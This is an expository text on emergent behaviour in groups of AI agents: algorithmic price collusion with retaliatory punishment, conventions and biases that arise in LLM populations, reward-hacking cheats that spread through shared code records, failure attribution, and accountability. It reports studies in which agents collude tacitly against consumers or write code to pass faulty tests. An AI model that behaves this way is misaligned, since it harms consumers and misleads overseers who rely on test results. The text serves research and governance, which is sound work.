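There appears to be no public example of a regulator accepting a safety case for the emergent behaviour of a robot swarm. Regulators are still working out what to require for single robots. In September 2024, six British bodies, including those for workplace safety, nuclear power, rail and aviation, met researchers in Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports what evidence those bodies expected.

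The list included both simulations and physical tests, coverage of fallback modes as well as normal operation, and a clear statement of every assumption. Developers should also show that the safety system is independent of the AI and that a person can intervene when necessary. The participants found that the lack of established standards for autonomous robots complicated approval. *The Safety of Autonomy A Systematic Approach* similarly found that general frameworks for autonomous systems lack objective criteria that developers could be shown to meet. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists demonstrating acceptable assurance in nuclear inspection as an open problem.

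A swarm would have to meet all these expectations for the group as well as for each robot. The easiest safety case to accept would probably involve identical robots that have stopped learning, in a fenced area closed to the public, with one owner and a tested way to stop them all. A warehouse at night could meet those conditions, but the cloakroom, with its guests and fire exit, meets few of them.

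## Habits that groups of agents learn without being told: prices, conventions and cheating

The cloakroom robots followed rules engineers had written. Programs that learn while interacting with one another can also develop habits that nobody programmed, and testing any one program alone may not reveal them. Researchers have found such habits in simulated markets, word games and teams of coding agents, mostly by interfering with a group and recording how it reacted.

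### Programs that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two firms sell similar products and a separate program sets each firm's price. In each period, the programs simultaneously choose from 15 prices. Each then receives its own profit and both prices as data for its next choice. The programs cannot exchange messages, start with no knowledge of the market, and aim only to maximise long-run profit.

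They use Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with 225 rows, one for every pair of prices the firms could have charged in the last period, and 15 columns, one for every price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from making that choice in that situation. After each period the program updates the cell it has just used:

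new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

The learning rate, α, determines how much one experience counts, and δ determines how much future profit counts. Suppose a program earns 2 per period at a high price. With δ = 0.95, this is worth 2 / (1 − 0.95) = 40 in the long run. In the program's table, the value of undercutting its rival is 42, so it tries a lower price. It earns 3, but the rival reacts and the next period starts from a situation worth only 37. Undercutting was therefore worth 3 + 0.95 × 37 = 38.15, and with α = 0.15 the estimate drops from 42 to about 41.4. After five such experiences the estimate is below 40, and the program stops undercutting.

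To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what the firms would earn if each chose its best price for one period, given the other's price. Monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set both prices. If these are 100 and 200 and the programs earn 185 on average, the profit gain is 85%.

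Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. In the combination the researchers studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments, pairs of people often kept prices high, but groups of three rarely did and groups of four almost never did, though some later groups had more success doing so.

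### Forcing one program to cut its price

Two programs might charge high prices because they have learned to coordinate, or because they have failed to discover the benefits of undercutting. In the second case, any competent rival could take their customers. To tell these cases apart, Calvano and colleagues waited until both programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both continue as they had learned.

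The other program responded by cutting its own price about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. This was still above the competitive price of about 1.47. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the total profit of the program that made it.

Economists call this pattern punishment, and many reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that the threat of punishment sustains. The reaction to small cuts is especially good evidence of punishment, because both programs cut their prices further in the next period before returning to the old price, which a system drifting back to its resting point would not do.

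The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Programs with no record of past prices priced almost competitively, because they could not react to a cut. When δ was 0.35, which gave future losses little weight, the profit gain fell to 16%, and most of that could have come from rounding to the 15 available prices.

Calvano and colleagues could read every table and still could not describe a typical strategy, because each pair had developed its own. When they matched programs that had already settled on a strategy with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% before recovering. Most of the coordination was therefore specific to the pair. An operator who could read one program's entire table still could not predict its prices without knowing which program it faced.

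### Whether the learning is too slow to matter

At the midpoint of the settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If prices change every five minutes, that is about eight years, during which the firm would often charge random prices. Critics also point out that a competitor could exploit such a program.

Calvano and colleagues accepted that the time scale was an open issue, but replied that prices began to rise long before the programs had settled, and that firms can train programs in simulation before using them. The rematched pairs partly support the second point, because they settled in less than a tenth of the original time.

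Much of the objection does not apply to language models, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 into the same kind of market for only 300 periods. Each agent received the recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

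The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they repeated that profit was the main goal. In the other, they encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both versions, and total profits under the first came close to a monopoly's. Later tests with GPT-5.2 gave similar results. A company could choose between two such wordings without realizing that its choice would affect prices.

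To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Over 3,024 such reruns, prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The researchers also erased the agents' other notes, which may account for part of the change, but erasure alone could not have moved prices in opposite directions.

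The evidence that these agents punished each other is weaker. When one agent's price was 1 dollar lower, the other's price in the next period was on average about 10 cents lower under the first version of the instructions and 2 cents lower under the second. These figures come from ordinary play, so they are weaker evidence of cause than a test that forces one agent to cut its price.

Asking a model about its intentions is no substitute for such tests. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not. Agents can also coordinate on things other than prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided a market without communicating directly, each specialising in different goods.

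Evidence from real markets is harder to get because companies rarely disclose what their pricing software does. The best-known study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) and cited by Fish and colleagues, covers German petrol stations. Profit margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both had adopted it. One would expect this pattern if the software weakened competition, since software that merely forecast demand better should also have raised margins at stations with no rivals. However, the researchers had to infer from changes in pricing patterns which stations had adopted the software, and they could not force a price cut to see how a rival would respond.

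### How the law treats prices that nobody agreed

Competition law mainly prohibits agreements. Two fuel station owners who fix a price by telephone break the law, but two who read each other's signs and both keep prices high generally do not. Economists call the second case tacit collusion. According to Calvano and colleagues, the law is lenient because tacit collusion among people was thought to be very difficult to achieve and because courts would struggle to find a remedy. A judge can hardly order a station owner to ignore a competitor's sign, for example.

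Learned coordination between programs weakens the first reason but not the second. It also complicates accountability. The economist Timo Klein, whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned that such cases may be very difficult to prosecute because a company may not know what strategy its software has learned.

Recent American laws deal mostly with software that competitors share. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits firms from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends. In October 2025 New York passed a law against software that coordinates rents among landlords. Neither law seems to cover two firms whose separate programs learned from public prices to stop undercutting each other, because the firms have no agreement and no common coordinator.

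Enforcers have nonetheless signalled that ignorance will be a weak excuse. Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He argued that a company cannot claim to take compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. His statement describes enforcement policy and does not make tacit collusion illegal, but it gives companies a reason to test their software before investigators do.

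### Names that a group prefers and its members do not

Agents can also develop shared preferences when no profit is at stake. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances*, 2025) used a naming game, an established model of how a group comes to share a word. Typically, 24 copies of a language model played in random pairs. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the two picks matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt contained its last five games but did not mention that the agent belonged to a larger group.

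With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Such a convention can be useful, like everyone driving on the same side of the road.

However, the groups favoured some names over equivalent ones. To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, and examined agents based on Llama 3.1. In their first game, these agents chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Their choices were still balanced in the second game, but M's share had risen to 56% by the third, and the group went on to favour it.

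The cause lies in how agents react to failure. An agent almost always repeats its letter after a match and almost always switches after a mismatch. An agent that has failed twice, first by playing M against Q and then by playing Q against M, chooses M next 85% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history chooses Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this make M succeed slightly more often, and each success makes the next more likely.

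In one sense, then, every agent had the preference from the start, as a reaction to certain histories, so a test with an empty history could not reveal it.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds its convention. Once every agent had settled on the same letter, they added a minority of committed agents that always played the other one. Experiments with people have suggested that a committed minority of about 25% is enough to convert a group. Among language models the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. The 2% figure comes from groups of 48 copies of Llama 3, where it amounts to one agent. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. An attacker who controlled a single agent could therefore convert some groups but have no effect on others.

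### Why the number of agents matters

A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), replaced the letters with pairs of socially loaded words and varied the size of the group. Groups sometimes exaggerated a preference their members already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed one when their members were neutral. For example, individual agents based on four different models had nearly identical tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but with two of the models the groups favoured "her", and with the other two they favoured "his".

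Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", three agents settled on "African" in 60% of runs. The share rose to 72% with ten agents, 98% with a hundred and practically 100% with a thousand. With "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents preferred "straight" but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so a developer who tested groups of five would have missed the reversal. Flint, quoted by City St George's, the London university where he works, suggested that current tests may miss risks at particular sizes because "nobody thought to vary the number".

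These choices between isolated words show how a preference can arise in a group, but they are weak evidence of how the same models would treat people in a real task. All the agents in a group were also copies of one model, and each could interact with any other. A company's agents may run on several models and exchange messages only within their own teams.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found a different effect of size. In their experiment, which *Science Advances* published in 2026, each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents receive a list of everyone's current choice and choose again. They have no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. For most models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed a formula from the physics of magnets:

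P = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the first option's lead, as a share of the group, and β is the "majority force", which measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose that 60 of 100 agents hold the first option, so m = 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent has a 55% chance of choosing that option, which is below its current 60% share, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 3, the chance is 77% and the majority tends to grow.

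The critical value of β is 1, but to reach complete agreement within a reasonable time, a group needs a β of roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each model has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though they could afford only one full run of GPT-4 Turbo at that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

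In the naming game, by contrast, larger groups generally still agreed and did so more predictably. The difference probably arises because each agent in De Marzo's experiment receives a list of choices that grows with the group, whereas an agent in the naming game deals with only one partner at a time. An operator who adds agents therefore needs to know how information reaches them as well as how many there are.

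The models in De Marzo's experiment are at least two years old, and more capable models generally held larger groups together, so the limit on group size may be much higher for current models. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo cautioned that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. He also described newer work in which groups of individually well-behaved agents settled into harmful states through conformity alone. Restoring the original conditions did not simply reverse the shift.

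### Cheating that passes from agent to agent

Conformity becomes more serious when the behaviour that spreads breaks a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, meaning that the design and analysis of each were fixed in advance. They involved about 20,000 agents, most of them based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which demanded a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited tricks to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

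In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Automatic labels marked code as accepted if it passed the tests, and as rejected otherwise, so a successful cheat counted as accepted work. These results for GPT-5.6 Luna come from several experiments:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
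| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had examined, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The 33% is surprising, because those agents had no cheat to copy. Vaid traced most of it to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave single agents the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from a team's instructions, only 4 of 68 did. An operator might well write that sentence without expecting it to encourage cheating.

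The gap between 94% and 4% probably exaggerates the effect of a teammate's example. Those agents worked in live teams, and a team with only honest work in its record may have had a problem on which cheating was difficult. Vaid ruled out this explanation in a later experiment by planting the records himself. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. The effect is still large, but the starting rates show that an agent's instructions also strongly affect how often it cheats without an example.

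Agents may treat the record as permission to cheat, or they may learn from it how to cheat, and both explanations have support. Changing only the label on a cheat changed how many agents followed it, which suggests permission matters. But agents whose honest code kept failing could also find code in the record that passed, which would explain why many still cheated after seeing a cheat marked as rejected. Rejecting bad work therefore does not undo its influence if other agents can still read it. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting it would help.

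One experiment tested how far a single cheat could spread, using 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the record carried no labels. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

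Those two percentages are weaker evidence of causation than the planted records, because Vaid chose only the first cheater and the others started cheating on their own. How far cheating spread also depended on the task. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. Vaid found that when the record carried no labels, a message in the team chat naming the faulty test cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after the warning. A similar note had almost no effect when it was placed in the record, above an honest agent's code, instead of in the chat.

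Habits also carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem and an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore remove much of the habit, but it would also discard useful experience.

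Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This shows that cheating does not always spread, but it does not make one company's models a safe choice in general. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a deliberately faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a more realistic case from September 2026, in which cheating spread among agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, including fraudulent ones, and agents that searched the library for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs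 instead. Undesired behaviour also seems to have spread among the OpenAI agents that formed their own network in July 2026, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says the strength of the effect is not yet clear.

### Testing a group by changing one thing

If each agent has the 7% chance of cheating that Vaid measured, an operator who tests ten agents in isolation has a 48% chance (0.93¹⁰) of seeing no cheating. If the operator planted one accepted instance of cheating in the shared record, nine or ten of the ten agents would probably cheat. Testing more agents in isolation would give a better estimate of the 7%, but it would not show how agents react to a teammate's cheating.

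The test needs a comparison group that is identical except for the planted cheat. Otherwise the operator could not tell whether the agents were reacting to the cheat or to something else, such as the sentence about acceptance. This comparison is easier to make with software than with people. Fish and colleagues could return to any point in a run, change one agent's notes and continue from there. An operator can do the same with a saved copy of a working group if the system saves every agent's memory and the shared record at the same moment. Using a copy also avoids planting a cheat in real work or starting a real price war.

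The change to test depends on the habit the operator suspects. To find out whether pricing programs punish each other, the operator can force a price cut. To find out how easily an outsider could redirect a group, the operator can add stubborn agents one at a time until the group changes its behaviour. Safeguards also need testing, because a warning that works in the agents' chat may not change their recorded actions. The operator should repeat each test at several group sizes, including the size planned for actual use.

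Testing large groups of agents takes many model runs. Flint and colleagues reduced the number of runs by recording each model's probability of choosing each word after every possible history. With two words and a memory of five games, there are only 1,365 histories, so they could store the probabilities in a table and simulate groups of 10,000 or more without running the model again. In checks, the simulations closely matched real runs. This shortcut depends on the game being very small. Agents that exchange ordinary messages have far too many possible histories to list, so the operator can test only a few and may choose the wrong ones.

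A test result also applies only to the group that produced it. The pricing programs lost most of their coordination when they were paired with new partners, then regained much of it. Replacing a model, adding a supplier's agents or letting the group learn for another month could also remove a habit or create one, so the operator needs to test again after any of these changes.

The hardest case is a group whose members belong to different owners. A shop can copy its own pricing program but not its competitor's, and sharing the two programs for a joint test could itself look like collusion. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities can demand companies' pricing programs and test them in a simulated market, which they could not do with human managers. Their rematching experiment suggests that investigators should demand all the competitors' programs, with everything the programs have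 learned intact. If investigators test one firm's program against a stand-in, they may at first find prices close to the competitive level, even if the real pair had kept prices high for years.

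## Tracing a failure to an agent, and from the agent to a person

Testing a group of agents can reveal some of its behavior patterns, but some failures will still happen after deployment. Someone then has to work out which agent caused the failure and which person or company is accountable for that agent. Researchers call the first task "failure attribution", and since 2025 they have measured how well language models do it. Identifying the accountable person or company depends on records and the law.

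### The earliest mistake that mattered

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a dataset for testing failure attribution. The aim is to find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. If τ′ is the same run with one agent's mistake corrected, that mistake is decisive when

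Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the first one counts, and the agent that made it is the responsible agent.

Suppose three AI agents have to work out the cost of 30 adult train tickets. The correct answer is 30 × €40 = €1,200.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting it save the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher | Opens the right price list | No mistake to correct |
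| 2 | Researcher | Reports the child fare, €25 | Yes |
| 3 | Calculator | Gets €750, but labels the tickets as bus tickets | No, the total would still be wrong |
| 4 | Checker | Approves €750 without opening the price list | Yes |

Steps 2 and 4 both qualify, and step 2 came first, so the researcher is responsible. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the steps after a correction are correct. If the calculator had also multiplied wrongly, they would still name the researcher, even though the run would still have failed if only the fare had been corrected.

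*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If a later agent had the explicit job of catching the mistake, the decisive step is the one where that agent fails to catch it, so the checker is responsible. Both rules are reasonable, so anyone who relies on an attribution needs to know which one produced it.

### How well language models find it

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. A program assembled 126 of the teams, and people designed the remaining one, a general-purpose team called Magentic-One. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

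Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and the decisive step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. These are averages over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
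| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Different methods scored best at identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failure, and the best score for steps was barely above chance. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps. They were more useful in aggregate, as each correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors across all of Magentic-One's failures. That helps a developer decide which agent to improve, but someone harmed by a particular failure needs a correct answer about that failure.

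Newer methods do much better. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on the same 184 failures, and their own method, DeFA, identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. DeFA uses a language model to link each step to the earlier steps whose content it used. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and went, and chooses among the candidates.

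In one failure, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. A web-browsing agent retrieved the table at step 12, an assistant compared the lists at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19. The correct answer was six. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so DeFA ruled out the web-browsing agent and attributed the error to the assistant's comparison.

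The same language model found the right step in only 17.9% of cases when given the whole log at once, so a newer model alone would not have produced DeFA's result.

DeFA did even better, at 80.3% for steps, on 300 text runs from a larger dataset, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) describes building 12,326 failed runs by adding one error to a successful run and keeping the cases that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but the added errors can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one of the systems, the agent's recorded reasoning nearly always stopped after the added error. Picking the last step with any reasoning, without reading the text, gave the right answer in 310 of 311 runs.

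Models that Xu and Gao trained on those runs scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. Ordinary language models lost at most 9 points, so this clue probably doesn't explain DeFA's score. Planted errors may still be easier to spot than natural ones. On another dataset, a simple program that read one message at a time found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. The 52.7% on natural failures is therefore a better guide to real use.

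### Disagreement and missing records

Even 52.7% is hard to interpret, because the experts who supply the answers often disagree. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 runs differed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, for example, while another would accept an attempt to write code. The paper proposes ranking steps by how many experts blame them. For someone deciding who should pay, blame from all three experts is much stronger evidence than blame from one.

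Incomplete logs also limit what investigators can find out. Many logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. In the train example, such a log would show the €25 fare but not the price list, so an investigator could not tell whether the researcher misread the page or the page was wrong. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When were ones that developers could not reliably attribute from outputs alone.

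They then collected 220 failures with full records. A language model that could search a full record named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the model rerun the system from a suspicious step raised its accuracy on steps only from 30% to 33%. Saving what each agent receives therefore takes little effort and improves an investigation, but the operator has to start before a failure occurs.

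### Why teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for common causes of failure. They sorted failures in 1,642 runs, from seven software frameworks for building agent teams, into 14 types, a classification they call MAST.

| Category | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying an assigned role (1.5%) |
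| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Many of these failures can be traced beyond the agent to whoever built the team. If an agent repeats a step forty times because nobody gave it a stopping rule, failure attribution identifies the agent, but the fix is for its designer to add one.

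The percentages describe the frameworks in the study, and other systems fail in other ways. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, and 63% of them were of types that MAST does not include.

MAST also leaves out problems that arise when agents work for different people. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private files and its own client. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some agents reported that documents were "not provided" even though another agent, which they had never contacted, had them. Anyone who read only the final report would blame the client for failing to supply the documents.

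Instructions also changed as agents passed them on. Price ceilings and approval requirements disappeared or became looser. Some final records no longer showed whose instructions had authorised an action, so identifying the right agent would not be enough to trace the action to a person.

### Records that lead back to a person

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), AI governance researcher Alan Chan and his colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier that links its actions to its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. An "agent card" attached to the identifier would hold further information about the agent. Activity logs would record what the agent did, and real-time monitoring could flag some problems as they happened.

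Existing login systems do only part of this tracing. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an OAuth token cannot link an agent's activity across different companies or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. Someone could therefore split a harmful task among several sub-agents, each of which would look harmless.

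A related proposal by Tobin South, Chan and others extends these login standards with a delegation record, which identifies the person who gave the authority, the agent that received it and the limits on its use. Suppose a manager authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to €5,000. The agent creates a sub-agent to buy printers but does not pass on the limit, and the sub-agent spends €8,000. From the shop's receipt alone, the sub-agent would appear to have overspent. With a record of each delegation, an investigator could see that the purchasing agent had not passed on the limit. A shop that checked the whole chain of delegations could also have refused the order.

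Identifiers have limits. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users. A website that serves people as well as agents can't easily demand an agent's identifier from every visitor. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* that an agent card can document what an agent is allowed to do but does not enforce those permissions. For agents that manage computer networks, they recommend linking each increase in authority to specific tools, independent checks and audit duties.

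Logs have gaps too, especially between organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, notes that each organisation's logs and identity systems normally stop at its own boundary. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent agree on a contract neither company wanted, each company has half the record. Organisations can agree in advance to share identity systems and logs, but those whose agents meet on the open internet may not have done so. Logs must also be accurate, and accuracy was a problem with OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

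### What governments ask for

Reid and colleagues recommend that every agent have an identifiable party who answers for its actions and for the limits placed on it. In August 2026 they still listed standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure.

In February 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying agents, authorising their actions and auditing them. The paper, which imposed no duties, proposed building on existing identity standards and invited comments.

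Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access, divide responsibility clearly among the people and companies involved, and decide which actions need a person's approval. The framework is voluntary, but a court or customer could use it to judge whether an organisation took reasonable care.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, with binding duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems to record events automatically and to let people understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short if harm is discovered later, for example when a rejected applicant learns of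 a pattern of discrimination.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) reports that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already face safety rules. An agent that orders office supplies would probably not count as high-risk, so the duties would not cover the €8,000 printer order even after they take effect.

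### The argument that nobody is responsible

Good records can show who built and operated an agent, but some philosophers doubt that any of these people deserves the blame for what it does. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on its experience after deployment, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it. Blaming them would be unfair, and the machine cannot be held responsible either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

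The pricing programs that learned, without instruction, to keep prices high fit his description well.

An older difficulty arises even when the systems do not learn. So many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing.

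Suppose that five companies each skip a safety check, and that each check had a 40% chance of catching a fault that later injures someone. Each company can truthfully argue that the injury would probably have happened even if it alone had done its check. But if the checks are independent, all five together would have had about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of catching the fault and preventing the injury. A court that considered each company separately might still find that none had probably caused it.

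In practice, somebody often gets blamed anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish studied the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, and found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operators, who had only limited control over the automated system. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

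The people who supervise agents could easily end up in that position. If someone has six seconds to approve each action taken by a large group of agents, their name in the log makes them look responsible for decisions they could hardly examine. Courts don't always hold only the nearest person responsible, though. After the Überlingen collision, three managers were convicted.

### Responsibility for deploying the machine

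One reply to Matthias is that responsibility requires less foresight than he claims. The owner of a dog that has bitten people is responsible for letting it loose in a playground if they know the kind of harm that might follow, even if they can't predict the next bite. Similarly, Waymo could have foreseen that a power cut might make many of its cars request help at once, without knowing which cars would stop on 20 December 2025.

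Medsker and Virmani apply this argument to AI agents. If an agent deletes a company's live database, it was people who chose its training, gave it permission to delete data and put it into service. Medsker and Virmani object to explaining such a failure by calling the system "autonomous". Engineers use the word for a machine that works without step-by-step instructions, but moral philosophers use it for a being that can choose its own principles. Confusing the two meanings makes the human decisions harder to notice.

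This reply works best when the kind of harm is already known. Before November 2026, an operator who promised a team of agents to accept code that passed the visible tests could plausibly have claimed not to know that this would encourage cheating. An operator who makes the same promise now has a weaker excuse, because a published experiment has measured the effect. Research into failures therefore narrows the responsibility gap over time, but it does little for the first victims of a new kind of failure.

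An agent's failure may trace back to many people. Different people may have trained the model, set its permissions and approved its use, and each may have relied on the others to be careful.

### Liability without fault

Lawmakers can avoid the question of blame by making a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability, and many countries already apply it to defective products. It suits learning machines because the injured person does not have to prove that anyone could have predicted the machine's behaviour.

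Making companies pay for the damage their agents cause, regardless of fault, can also make them more careful. Suppose an agent causes €100,000 of damage once in every 10,000 tasks, or €10 per task on average, and a €4 check on each task would halve the damage. A company that has to pay for all the damage saves €5 per task by spending €4, so it has a reason to add the check. Under a rule based on fault, it would have that reason only if it expected a court to consider it careless to omit the check.

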